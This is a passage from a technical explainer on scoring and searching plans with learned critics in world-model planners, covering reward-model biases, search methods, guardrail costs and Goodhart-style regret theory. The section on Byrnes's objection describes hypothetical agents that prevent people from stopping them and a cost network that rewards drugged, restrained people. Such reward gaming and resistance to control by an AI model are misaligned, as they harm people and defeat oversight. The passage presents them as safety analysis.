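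The shuffled pairs don't train the critic to prefer either plan, since both have their steps in a sensible order. The progress pairs may bias it against the second plan, because filling a washing-up bowl looks like a step from another task. A judge of chatbot answers would probably favour the first plan for its explanations, and that plan's comments on the repaired tyre would also match the goal well. None of the sources is designed to train the critic to detect a missing step about a nail. The critic would be more likely to catch the omission if VLWM predicted the second puncture and included it in the rollout, since a tyre that goes flat again clearly conflicts with the goal.

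Other plans do well by one source's standard and badly by another's. The low-cost plan for using a tapping gun in Chen and colleagues' paper has the user insert a gun head before removing the existing one. Its next-to-last steps are "Emphasize the completion of the task" and "Conclude the demonstration". The plan does well on relevance, since nearly every step mentions the gun or the demonstration, but badly on order. Greater weight on relevance would explain the low cost, but the output doesn't show what the critic responded to.

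The balance between the sources presumably depends on how many pairs each supplied, which Chen and colleagues don't report. The whole training run covers only about 346,000 examples. The videos and written reasoning alone provide over six times as many plans, each of which could yield several pairs, so the researchers must have used only part of what was available. They also limited each input to 1,536 tokens (words or pieces of words). The ten-step tomato-and-egg rollout and its goal take up roughly 1,000 tokens, which leaves room for perhaps five more steps with descriptions of the same length.

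Neither the main text nor the appendices of the September 2025 paper report an experiment that trains the critic without the chatbot answers or without the search data, so the effect of the borrowed data on the critic's judgement of plans is unknown. The paper's critic ablations, experiments that leave out one component to see what it contributed, remove parts of the input instead, either the interpretation of the goal or the descriptions of changing states.

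### Length and style

Another risk with the chatbot answers is that judges' preferences often correlate with features that have little to do with quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones, which can lead a reward model to treat length as a sign of quality. But *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred answers were only slightly longer on average, and that length alone could not separate them from rejected ones.

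Trained models can nevertheless strongly favour some styles of answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and language-model judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several such cues by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used mathematics questions, whose answers can grow longer while remaining correct, and found that one reward model favoured verbosity while some state-of-the-art models penalized it.

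VLWM writes all its rollouts in the same format, so candidate plans are unlikely to differ in their use of bold type or bullet points. They do differ in length and detail, and it is not obvious how to correct for this, since a plan may be shorter because it leaves out a necessary step. Earlier work cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* found that balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers weakened the link between length and reward but lowered overall accuracy. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

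*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* proposes a more targeted remedy, which is to rewrite an answer to show the unwanted feature and then add a pair in which the rewritten version is the worse one. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on a benchmark in which the better answer always has the plainer style. A similar test for planners could compare polished plans that fail with terse ones that work, like the two plans for the punctured tyre.

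Bias can also enter through the choice of who writes the answers. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied datasets in which one larger language model writes every preferred answer and one smaller model every rejected answer. Suppose that a feature such as a bold heading appears in a fraction $p_c$ of the preferred answers and a smaller fraction $p_r$ of the rejected ones. Someone who always picks the answer with the heading, and tosses a coin if both or neither have one, will be right with probability

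$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

If the fractions are 80% and 20%, this person gets 80% of the labels right without reading the content. Collecting more answers from the same two models doesn't help, because the difference between their habits stays the same.

The differences in style were easy to detect. When Alibaba's Qwen3-4B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the preferred answer was longer in about 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset built with many models and a language-model judge. Pairs from two OLMo models showed almost no difference in length. Yet a simple classifier given only formatting features, excluding length, separated preferred from rejected answers to school mathematics problems with a score of 83%, where guessing would score 50%. The score was 100% for another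 pair of models, which Curci and colleagues chose to show how extreme the problem can be.

Curci and colleagues also trained language models on such data by direct preference optimization. The original many-model dataset raised one small model's average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while single-pair datasets barely changed it. Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved on the single-pair average for three of the four models trained. These results concern chatbots trained on the pairs, not separate critics, and Curci and colleagues didn't test the datasets used for VLWM. But a critic trained on the same pairs would have the same shortcut available, so it would be worth checking who wrote each side of the chatbot data.

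Writing style mostly doesn't reveal which version of a VLWM edited plan is the good one, because the same model extracted the steps in both versions with the same instructions. But the bad versions are damaged artificially, so the critic may learn to recognize that damage instead of the mistakes that real plans contain.

### Failures for robots

Robot researchers have also had to create examples of failure, because many of their recordings show an expert completing a task. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) creates them by playing part of a successful video backwards. After a robot reaches for a cup and grasps it, for example, the video runs in reverse for a few frames, so the robot seems to drop the cup and back away.

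Their reward model learns to predict progress at each frame rather than a preference between two videos. In an ordinary demonstration of $T$ frames, the target at frame $t$ is $t/T$. If the rewinding starts at frame $i$, the target $t$ frames later is $(i-t)/T$. With 20 frames and a rewind from frame 12, progress climbs to 0.6 and falls to 0.35 after five reversed frames. Training also includes videos paired with the wrong instruction, with a target of zero at every frame. These resemble VLWM's unrelated steps, except that the entire video is irrelevant to the goal.

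Zhang and colleagues tested the model on simulated tasks that it had not seen in training. For each task they gathered failed, nearly successful and successful attempts by robots that were still learning, and compared the model's ranking of them with the true one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one, was 0.82. It fell to 0.56 without rewound videos in the training data, so these artificial failures helped the model recognize real ones. Some rewound videos show physically impossible events, but Zhang and colleagues argue that these do no harm because nothing like them will occur in use.

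Another of their experiments shows that a model trained on successes can easily take a shortcut. When they gave the network the position of every frame in the video, its scores followed the progress of successful demonstrations more closely (0.85 instead of 0.79), but its ranking of the mixed attempts worsened from 0.82 to 0.71. They suspect that the network had learned to predict rising progress whatever the video showed. VLWM's critic could learn a similar shortcut, since adding a valid step always lowers the target cost. Its training data has no pairs in which a plan undoes its own work, such as by refitting a wheel and then removing it.

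*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) combines rewinding with comparisons between whole videos. Its dataset contains over a million recordings, including many failed attempts. Each pair compares a success with a failure at the same task, a video that fits the instruction with one from a different task, or a video with a rewound version of itself. The network reads both videos together and predicts which is better, while also learning to estimate progress in the first. This estimate serves as the reward when there is only one video to judge. The researchers cut every video to eight frames to keep the network from using length as a clue.

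Comparisons let Liang and colleagues use recordings that they could not score directly. It is hard to judge how much progress a robot had made when it dropped a cup, but easy to judge that a robot that delivered the cup did better. In some datasets, the recordings also continue for varying lengths of time after the task is finished, which makes the progress targets unreliable, so they used those datasets only for comparisons.

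They then measured what the pairs contributed. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the model ranks failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the correct order and −1 when it reverses that order. The simulated tests contained only failures and successes.

| Training signal | Simulated tasks | Real robots in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Progress and pairs, without recorded failures | 0.74 | 0.54 |
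| Progress and pairs, with recorded failures | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Manufactured pairs produced the larger gain on real robots, while recorded failures produced the larger gain in simulation. The simulated failures were also manufactured, by replaying successful demonstrations with random errors added to each movement. But unlike a shuffled plan, each replay was run through the simulator's physics, so the failures resulted from the actions. Some of the gain in simulation may also come from the extra data, since the failures more than doubled the number of simulated recordings. All of these scores are for a model that takes videos as input and is trained on progress targets as well as pairs, so the gains may differ in size for a critic of written plans.

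Another method is to keep the recording and change the goal. Liang and colleagues included about 45,000 recordings from RoboReward, an earlier reward model. Its developers had a vision-language model write new instructions for successful videos, so that the same behaviour counted as a failure. In VLWM's data, a good plan for tomato and eggs could similarly become a bad one if the goal were changed to tomato and eggs without salt. The plan would still be fluent, on topic and in the right order, so the critic could find the fault only by comparing the outcome with the goal.

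## How the scores select or steer plans

A planner can use a critic's scores only to choose among finished plans, or also to decide which plans to consider. The more the scores direct the search, the more accurate they have to be, because a harder search finds more of their errors. Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction for learned simulators in robotics, which may be good enough to rank control policies but unsafe for optimizing them if the optimizer can exploit the simulator's errors. The four methods below are ordered by how much the scores direct the search, from least to most.

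### Choosing among complete plans

The simplest method, which VLWM's search mode uses, is *best-of-N*:

1. The proposer writes N complete plans.
2. The world model predicts a rollout for each plan.
3. The critic gives each rollout a cost.
4. The planner keeps the plan with the lowest cost.

When Chen and colleagues asked people to compare VLWM's output with that of other models, VLWM searched over 20 plans. The critic doesn't alter the plans, so the result can't be better than the best of the 20.

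Best-of-N works as long as the critic gives the best plan the lowest cost. The order of the other 19 plans and the sizes of the gaps between costs don't matter. But a critic can rank most pairs correctly and still be useless for best-of-N. Suppose it orders 19 of the 20 plans perfectly but gives the lowest cost to the worst plan. It ranks 171 of the 190 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 90%, but the planner carries out the worst plan.

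### Pruning unfinished plans

Best-of-N spends as much effort on a plan that goes wrong at the first step as on any other. *Tree search* tries to abandon such plans early. In its simplest form, called beam search, it works as follows:

1. The proposer suggests several first actions.
2. The world model predicts the state after each one.
3. The critic scores each partial rollout.
4. The planner keeps the few with the lowest costs and drops the rest.
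5. The proposer suggests next actions for the ones that remain, and the cycle repeats until the plans are complete.

Three possible actions at each of five steps give 243 complete plans. A beam search that keeps two partial plans at a time scores three rollouts at the first step and six at each later one, or 27 in all. Chen and colleagues mention using partial plans to make VLWM's search more efficient.

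The saving depends on how well the critic judges unfinished plans. Suppose the goal is to replace a kitchen tap, and the proposer's suggestions lead to only three complete plans. The costs in this example are invented.

| Plan | Cost after first step | Cost when complete |
|---|---|---|
| A: Turn off the water at the mains; unscrew the old tap; fit the new one; turn the water on | 0.4 | −2.5 |
| B: Unpack the new tap; unscrew the old one; fit the new one; mop the floor | −0.6 | −0.7 |
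| C: Measure the old tap; order a new one; wait for it to arrive | −0.2 | 0.9 |

Best-of-N chooses plan A. A beam search that keeps two plans drops A after the first step, because turning off the water looks less like replacing a tap than unpacking one does. It completes B and C and chooses B, which floods the kitchen. The critic ranks the complete plans correctly, but the search never gets to see the complete version of A. (A proposer that suggested turning off the water again after the new tap was unpacked could still rescue the search.)

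To prune safely in tree search, the critic has to score a partial plan by the best result that could follow from it, not by how much of the task it has already done. If the right beginning has a 90% chance of surviving each of five independent rounds of pruning, it survives all five only 59% of the time. The critic therefore has to rank partial plans roughly correctly throughout the search, at least near the cut-off for keeping them.

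VLWM's critic is trained on partial plans, but the progress pairs compare a plan with a longer version of itself. They don't compare two sensible beginnings with different prospects, which is the choice between A and B. They also train the critic to lower the cost with each valid step, so a search that compared plans of different lengths might keep extending the longest one just because of its length.

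Other forms of tree search make pruning less final. *Monte Carlo tree search* records how often it has tried each branch and how well the attempts turned out, and it sometimes returns to a branch it has neglected. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods for language models, distinguishes process reward models, which score intermediate steps, from outcome reward models, which score only finished answers. It also describes trees in which every node is a complete solution and each branch is a revision of it. A planner built that way wouldn't need scores for unfinished plans, but it would have to run a full rollout at every node. Wei and colleagues consider tree search most effective where the final answer can be checked reliably, as in mathematics or programming, whereas a plan for replacing a tap can't be checked that way until someone has done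 the work and turned the water back on.

### Resampling around the best plans

Robot actions are usually lists of numbers, such as the movements of each joint, so a planner can generate new plans by varying the numbers in old ones. The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) does this with a probability distribution:

1. Sample many action sequences from a broad distribution.
2. Roll out each sequence and score the result.
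3. Keep the sequences with the lowest costs, called the elite.
4. Fit a new distribution to the elite, using its mean and its spread.
5. Sample again from the new distribution, and repeat.

Suppose a robot has to push a cube 10 centimetres, and the first samples are pushes of 2, 5, 9 and 14 centimetres. If the critic scores the last two highest, the new distribution has a mean of 11.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so most of the next samples will be near the right distance. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) ran CEM with 300 samples and an elite of 30 in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 rollouts per decision.

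Unlike best-of-N, CEM uses the scores to create new candidates. If the critic wrongly gives low costs to some strange kind of movement, a few samples of it can enter the elite, and the next round will contain more. The critic therefore has to rank plans correctly wherever the search goes, including among plans unlike any in the training pairs. Only the ranking matters, so doubling or cubing all the costs would not change which plans CEM chooses as the elite.

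A close relative, *model-predictive path integral control* (MPPI), depends on the size of the cost differences as well as the order of the plans. It averages all the samples, weighting each in proportion to $e^{-C/\lambda}$, where $C$ is the sample's cost and $\lambda$ is a temperature. Sommer and Schilling set $\lambda$ to 0.5. At that setting, the gap between VLWM's two taco plans would give the better one about seven million times the weight of the worse. Halving both costs would keep the plans in the same order but reduce the ratio to about 2,700. Training on preference pairs leaves the scale of the costs largely arbitrary, so an engineer who used such a critic with MPPI would have to tune the temperature to it.

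### Following the slope

If the critic and the world model are both differentiable, the planner can calculate how a small change in each action would change the cost. *Gradient search* uses this directly:

1. Start from one or more action sequences.
2. Roll out each sequence and compute its cost.
3. Calculate the slope of the cost with respect to every action, working back through the critic and the world model.
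4. Move each action a little way in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeat.

The update is $a \leftarrow a - \eta\,\nabla_a C$, where $C$ is the cost and $\eta$ is the step size. If the cost of pushing the cube $a$ centimetres is $(a-10)^2$, the slope at 4 centimetres is −12, and a step size of 0.1 changes the push to 5.2 centimetres. Sommer and Schilling usually improved 300 sequences at once over ten steps and executed the one with the lowest cost.

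Gradient search needs the learned cost to have correct slopes, which is a much stronger requirement than ranking plans in the correct order. Suppose the learned cost of a push of $a$ centimetres is $(a-10)^2 + 2\sin(20a)$, which is the true cost plus a small ripple. The ripple changes the cost by at most 2, so the critic still ranks a push of 6 centimetres, with a true cost of 16, above a push of 4, with a true cost of 36. But the ripple changes the slope by up to 40, which is enough to reverse its direction near 4 centimetres. The ripple would barely affect accuracy on preference pairs, but a gradient planner could get stuck in it. The gradient also passes through the world model, whose errors can push the actions in the wrong direction.

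VLWM can't use this method in its ordinary form because its actions are sentences, and a sentence like "preheat the skillet" can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps. Its planner has to choose among texts that a proposer wrote, which limits how much the search can exploit the critic.

### A planner that learns how to search

All four methods follow fixed rules. For RP1, Sommer and Schilling at Pantheon Industries instead trained a small network to improve plans. At each step, the network receives the current plan, the cost of its predicted final state and the slope of that cost, and returns a change to the plan. The network doesn't have to follow the slope, so it can learn when the slope is unreliable. The planner executes the plan after eight such changes, which take nine rollouts in total, including the first evaluation.

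The critic in RP1 is a goal-conditioned value function, not a critic trained on preference pairs. It estimates how many steps remain before the goal. It learns from recordings by *temporal-difference learning*, which uses the estimate for a later state to correct the estimate for an earlier one. The estimate for going from one state to another can differ from the estimate for going back, which is useful because some changes are harder to reverse than to make, such as cracking an egg.

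Sommer and Schilling give a mathematical reason for training a critic instead of relying on latent distance. Suppose one goal is 1 unit from the current state along one axis of the latent space, and another is 2 units away along a second axis. Stretching the first axis threefold puts the first goal 3 units away, so the second goal is now closer. If the encoder and the world model both use the stretched coordinates, their predictions are as accurate as before. So accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that latent distance ranks outcomes sensibly.

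RP1 was tested in simulation with two pretrained world models. In one task, a robot arm had to move a cube to a goal 25 basic actions away. With the first world model, LeWorldModel, RP1 succeeded in 92.7% of attempts, compared with 80.0% for CEM using a learned value and 74.0% for CEM using latent distance. An arm that did nothing succeeded in 56.0% of attempts, which makes these figures less impressive. The learned value did not always help. On a task of moving a two-jointed arm into position, it lowered CEM's success rate from 98.7% to 88.0%, though RP1 reached 100%.

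RP1 learned entirely from recordings, but choosing which trained version to report took 43,200 simulated episodes for each experimental setting. Sommer and Schilling took CEM's budget from earlier work and did not test other budgets. Comparing RP1's nine rollouts with CEM's number also exaggerates the time saved, because a graphics processor can run many of CEM's rollouts in parallel. RP1 was 13 times faster than CEM for a single planner and 67 times faster when 50 planners shared one processor.

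Some of RP1's plans failed because they relied on a false prediction by LeWorldModel that the cube would attach to the arm after a missed grasp. A better critic couldn't have prevented these failures, because the predicted final state showed the cube at its goal. Sommer and Schilling recorded RP1's attempts, retrained the world model on the recordings and then retrained the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the other world model, PLDM. They say retraining reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

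### Final states and whole paths

RP1's critic and the latent distances in the same experiments score only the end of a rollout. This is enough when the goal is a position and the route doesn't matter. But a final-state score can't distinguish a robot that carries a cup around a candle from one that carries it through the flame, since both may finish in the same predicted state. The final state may also be incomplete. A single image of the two-jointed arm doesn't show its speed, so Sommer and Schilling had to score the last two frames together.

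VLWM's critic reads the goal and the entire rollout. It needs the entire rollout because each paragraph describes a change, not the full state of the world. The last paragraph of a recipe may describe only the food being put on a plate, so the critic needs the earlier paragraphs to tell whether it was cooked. Reading the whole rollout also lets the critic penalize a bad step along the way, but it gives the critic more text to misread, such as confident remarks about progress.

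*Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun's (2024) slides for a lecture at Harvard, uses both kinds of score. A task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal, and separate guardrail costs apply to every state along the way.

### Guard-rails

The penalties that a user can add to VLWM's cost serve a similar purpose. Chen and colleagues don't give a formula for them, but the natural one is

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{critic}} + \sum_j w_j \sum_t g_j(\hat{s}_t)$$

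where $\hat{s}_t$ is the predicted state after step $t$, $g_j$ measures how badly that state breaks rule $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of the rule.

The weights are hard to choose because the critic's costs have no fixed scale. With a penalty of 3 for flooding the kitchen, the planner would usually avoid the flood when the plans' critic costs were close, but it would still choose a flooding plan whose critic cost was 8 points lower than the others'. The planner can avoid this by rejecting every plan that breaks a rule, but it may then have none left.

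A more serious limitation is that the penalties apply to predicted states, so they can't catch a harm that the rollout omits. Suppose the rule forbids water on the floor, and VLWM describes the second step of plan B as leaving the old tap off and the fitting ready for the new one. The penalty is zero because the text doesn't mention water. VLWM may be especially prone to such omissions. Chen and colleagues want its state descriptions to include all the consequences relevant to the task and as little else as possible, which may well exclude a harmful side effect. Search makes this worse because, of two equally dangerous plans, the one whose rollout omits the danger gets the lower cost.

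LeCun's slides propose planning for the worst case when the future is uncertain, by predicting several outcomes for each plan and judging it by the worst one. This would catch the flood if any of the predictions included it. Some rules can also apply to the actions themselves. For example, a program could reject any plan that removes a tap before turning off the water, whatever outcome the world model predicts, but someone would have to think of that rule in advance.

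LeCun makes stronger claims for guardrails than Chen and colleagues do. His slides describe them as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" and present the resulting systems as safe by design. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a later discussion, he compared the problem to making aeroplanes safe through careful engineering and regulation. Ivan Vendrov's *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that LeCun's original proposal doesn't specify what the guardrail terms would be.

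### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a powerful agent controllable or kind. Some of the terms LeCun suggests for this cost, such as hunger, pain and curiosity, could even work against control. An agent that minimizes "hunger", measured by its battery level, has a reason to make sure people can't stop it from recharging.

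LeCun also suggests social terms, such as a low cost when people nearby are happy. His paper doesn't explain how to compute them, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People would watch video from the robot and rate each frame on questions such as whether anyone is in pain. A network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and engineers would then freeze the network inside the cost module. Byrnes objects that this network might give an excellent score to a scene in which the robot has strapped people to beds and drugged them until they thank it.

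Byrnes identifies two places where the design depends on *generalization*, a trained network's ability to handle cases unlike its training examples. The frozen network has to score situations that no one rated, and the trainable critic has to predict the cost of plans that the agent has never tried. Both tasks are already difficult, and the planner makes them harder because its search for low costs tends to find situations in which one of the networks is wrong. Making the cost immutable, as LeCun proposes, keeps it from drifting but doesn't correct its mistakes. Byrnes considers penalizing unfamiliar plans, but he expects that the obvious ways of doing so would also stop the agent from learning or inventing anything new.

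One commenter objected that LeCun's cost module reads the world model's internal representation, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the first problem less severe, but said it would also make the ratings harder to collect, because people can't easily read that representation. Vendrov is more hopeful, and expects an agent that plans explicitly with a purely predictive world model to be much easier to interpret.

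Roman Leventov proposed changes to the design in a longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). An "Altruism Controller" would track how much a plan's cost depends on social terms and how much on terms such as power and resources. If the latter had an unusually large influence, the agent would reconsider the plan at a higher level. Leventov also suggested training extra critics to assess whether plans meet human standards in ethics, science and other fields. He conceded that the controller might fail and that people disagree about those standards. A commenter replied that it was unclear what code anyone would write, even if only one person's standards counted.

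Byrnes's argument concerns agents far more capable than VLWM, which proposes plans in words and chooses among a small number of them. VLWM has no intrinsic cost, so his first problem doesn't arise in the same form. His second problem still applies, because VLWM's critic also has to score plans unlike those it was trained on. RP1's reliance on impossible grasps is a small-scale example of the same mechanism, although its search exploited an error in the world model rather than the critic.

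## What theory says about choosing by an imperfect score

Byrnes argued in general terms that a search for low costs finds a network's mistakes. The damage depends on the kind of mistakes and the kind of search, and one can calculate it for simple planners.

### Three causes of a bad choice

A planner may flood the kitchen because no candidate plan turned off the water, because the world model wrongly predicted a dry floor, or because the critic gave the best score to a rollout that showed the flood. A better critic would help only in the last case.

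A little notation separates the world model's errors from the critic's. Let $J$ be the true cost of a course of events, $s_a$ the events that follow when the agent carries out plan $a$, and $\hat{s}_a$ the rollout that the world model predicts. The critic gives the rollout a cost $C(\hat{s}_a)$. The plan's *optimism*, how much better it looks than it turns out, is then

$$\varepsilon(a) = \underbrace{J(s_a) - J(\hat{s}_a)}_{\text{world-model error}} + \underbrace{J(\hat{s}_a) - C(\hat{s}_a)}_{\text{critic error}}$$

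If a flood has a penalty of 10 and a dry floor has a penalty of 1, and the critic assigns a penalty of 0.5 to a rollout that wrongly shows a dry floor, the world-model error is 9 and the critic error is 0.5. The two errors can also cancel, as when a critic that penalizes all loose pipes might make up for a world model that never predicts leaks.

Writing $C_{\text{true}}$ for the cost of the actual events and $C_{\text{pred}}$ for the critic's score gives

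$$C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \varepsilon(a)$$

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang et al., 2026) uses this equation for a planner that scores plans by latent distance. The same algebra applies to a preference-trained critic, except that someone has to choose the units of the true cost because the preference pairs don't determine them.

### Errors on a fixed set of plans

Let $\hat{a}$ be the plan with the lowest predicted cost and $a^*$ the plan in the same set with the lowest true cost. The planner chose $\hat{a}$, so $C_{\text{pred}}(\hat{a}) \le C_{\text{pred}}(a^*)$. Substituting the equation above on both sides gives

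$$C_{\text{true}}(\hat{a}) - \varepsilon(\hat{a}) \le C_{\text{true}}(a^*) - \varepsilon(a^*)$$

and rearranging gives a bound on the regret:

$$C_{\text{true}}(\hat{a}) - C_{\text{true}}(a^*) \le \varepsilon(\hat{a}) - \varepsilon(a^*)$$

Only the difference between the two errors matters, so an error shared by all the candidates doesn't change which one is chosen. Suppose three plans have true costs of 1, 2 and 6 and optimism of 50, 50.5 and 54. Their predicted costs are −49, −48.5 and −48. These are all far too low, but the planner still chooses the best plan. If the third plan's optimism rises to 56, its predicted cost falls to −50 and the planner chooses it instead. The regret is then 5, within the bound of 6.

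The bound holds wherever the errors come from, so it applies to VLWM's critic as well as to latent distance. It also holds after any rescaling of the critic's costs that keeps their order, since the same plan is chosen. But it doesn't account for coverage, because regret is measured against the best candidate and is zero if all the candidates are equally bad.

### Errors in the slope

Gradient search changes the plans as it goes, so it depends on how the error varies from one plan to the next. Differentiating the equation for predicted cost gives the direction in which the search moves:

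$$-\nabla_a C_{\text{pred}} = -\nabla_a C_{\text{true}} + \nabla_a \varepsilon$$

Liu and colleagues point out that one part of this direction improves the plan and the other part increases its optimism. In the cube-pushing example, the true cost is $(a-10)^2$. If optimism grows by 4 for each centimetre, the predicted cost is $(a-10)^2 - 4a$, which is lowest at 12 centimetres. A gradient search that starts from a short push passes the true optimum at 10 and continues towards 12. Between 10 and 12, the predicted cost falls from −40 to −44 while the true cost rises from 0 to 4. A planner that could choose only among pushes of 6, 9 and 10 centimetres would correctly pick 10.

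Gradient search can raise optimism more in plans with many numbers, because small errors in the slope add up. Suppose a plan has 100 coordinates and optimism rises by 0.1 for each unit increase in any coordinate. If each coordinate moves one unit up or down at random, most of the changes cancel, and optimism typically shifts by about 1. Gradient search can move every coordinate in the direction that raises optimism, for a total increase of 10. Random sampling would almost never find that combination. Liu and colleagues observed a similar contrast in a simulated maze, where their latent-distance scores ranked fresh proposals better than chance but not plans produced by a long gradient search.

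### Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

The regret bound doesn't show how large the errors of the chosen plan are likely to be. Estimating their size requires an assumption about how errors are distributed. Values, where higher is better, are easier to work with here.

Suppose each plan has a true value $V$ and an error $X$, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the critic's score is $S = V + X$. This critic orders 75% of random pairs correctly. Since value and error have the same variance, each accounts for half of a given score on average, so $E[V \mid S] = S/2$. If $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, the highest score among $N$ plans averages $\sqrt{2}\,m_N$, while the true value of the plan with that score averages $m_N/\sqrt{2}$.

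| Candidates | Score of chosen plan | Its true value | Its optimism | Value of best plan in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.87 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The chosen plan keeps improving as the planner considers more candidates, but its score rises twice as much as its true value. Average regret also grows, from 0.55 to 0.95, because the best plan in the set improves faster than the chosen one. Going from 20 candidates to 1,000 takes fifty times as many rollouts and raises the chosen plan's true value by less than one standard deviation.

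This calculation assumes that the critic's errors are unbiased and independent, which is unlikely to be true of a real plan critic. For example, a critic that overvalues confident remarks about progress will make its largest errors on plans whose rollouts contain many such remarks, and those plans may well be worse than average.

### Rare but very large errors

A plan with a score of 6 might be an excellent plan with a favourable error (a value of 3 and an error of 3) or an average plan with a very large error (a value of 0 and an error of 6). If values and errors are both standard normal, the excellent plan is about 8,100 times as likely. If the errors instead follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks similar in the middle but produces extreme values much more often, the average plan is more than eight times as likely as the excellent one.

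*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that errors in a score can cancel the whole benefit of selecting by it. The paper considers how the average true value of plans scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average returns to what it would be without selection. If the errors are light-tailed and the true values have no upper limit, the average rises without limit. Best-of-N selection behaves similarly, because the winning score tends to rise with N.

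Kwa and colleagues also found that the scores of two reward models for chatbots were consistent with light tails, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. They considered independence the more doubtful assumption and gave an example to show why it matters. In the example, values are standard normal, and the critic makes errors with a variance of 4 on mediocre plans, those with values between −1 and 1, but none on other plans. The errors average zero at every value, yet nearly all the extreme scores go to mediocre plans. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the chosen plan's value as 0, but it should be 1, because the better mediocre plans reach a very high score more often. With either limit, the chosen plan's value stops rising.

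Real plans can't be infinitely good, so results for bounded values are more relevant to planning. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the limits of best-of-N for bounded values. Suppose 20% of the proposer's plans work, and the critic's score is 1 for a working plan and 0 for a failing one, plus an error. The paper's theorems then give the following success rates as N grows without limit.

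| Distribution of the errors | Eventual success rate |
|---|---|
| Normal | 100% |
| Laplace with scale 1, whose tails fall off exponentially | 40% |
| Student's t | 20% |
| Normal, but more spread out on failing plans | 0% |

With Student's t errors, success may rise for a while before falling back to 20%, the rate for random choice. Errors that vary more on failing plans are more dangerous, even if they are normally distributed, because failing plans eventually get the highest scores. Gui and colleagues simulated this case with continuous values and found that best-of-N could do worse than random selection. In one of the simulations where best-of-N failed, the critic's rank accuracy was still 0.828.

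A plan critic could easily have this weakness. If working plans resemble the ones it was trained on and failing plans are often strange, its scores for the failures will probably vary more. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the damage begins. If the scores of correct and wrong answers are normal with means $\mu_c > \mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c < \sigma_w$, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

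$$N^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose correct answers score 1 higher than wrong answers on average, and the correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores rises from 1.3 to 1.5, $N^*$ falls from about 259 to about 7, but the critic's accuracy on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer falls only from 73% to 71%. We can therefore infer little from pairwise accuracy about how many candidates the planner can safely compare.

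### How far the choice departs from the proposer

Best-of-N has some protection against a bad critic because it draws every candidate from the proposer. One measure of how far its choices depart from the proposer's usual plans is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For best-of-N the divergence is at most

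$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is about 2.05 nats at N = 20 and 5.91 at N = 1,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. The bound is close when the proposer rarely writes the same plan twice, and loose when the proposer can write only a few distinct plans. If it can write only two plans, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many candidates the planner draws.

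Best-of-N also makes any given plan at most N times as likely as it is under the proposer. If the proposer generates a disastrous plan once in a million attempts, a planner that compares 20 candidates will choose it at most once in 50,000 searches on average, even if the critic gives it the best possible score. These limits assume nothing about the critic, but they require the candidates to be independent samples from the proposer. They apply to VLWM's search over 20 plans if it samples those plans independently, but not to the cross-entropy method or gradient search, which can reach plans very unlike any the proposer would generate.

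Staying close to the proposer doesn't ensure a good choice. Kwa and colleagues proved that when a critic's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence from its starting point and no gain in true value. A high win rate doesn't ensure a good choice either. Beirami and colleagues show that the chosen plan can beat a fresh plan from the proposer in up to N/(N+1) of comparisons, or 95% at N = 20, but the same imperfect critic judges those comparisons. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that such a win rate is compatible with large regret.

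### Coverage and the best number of candidates

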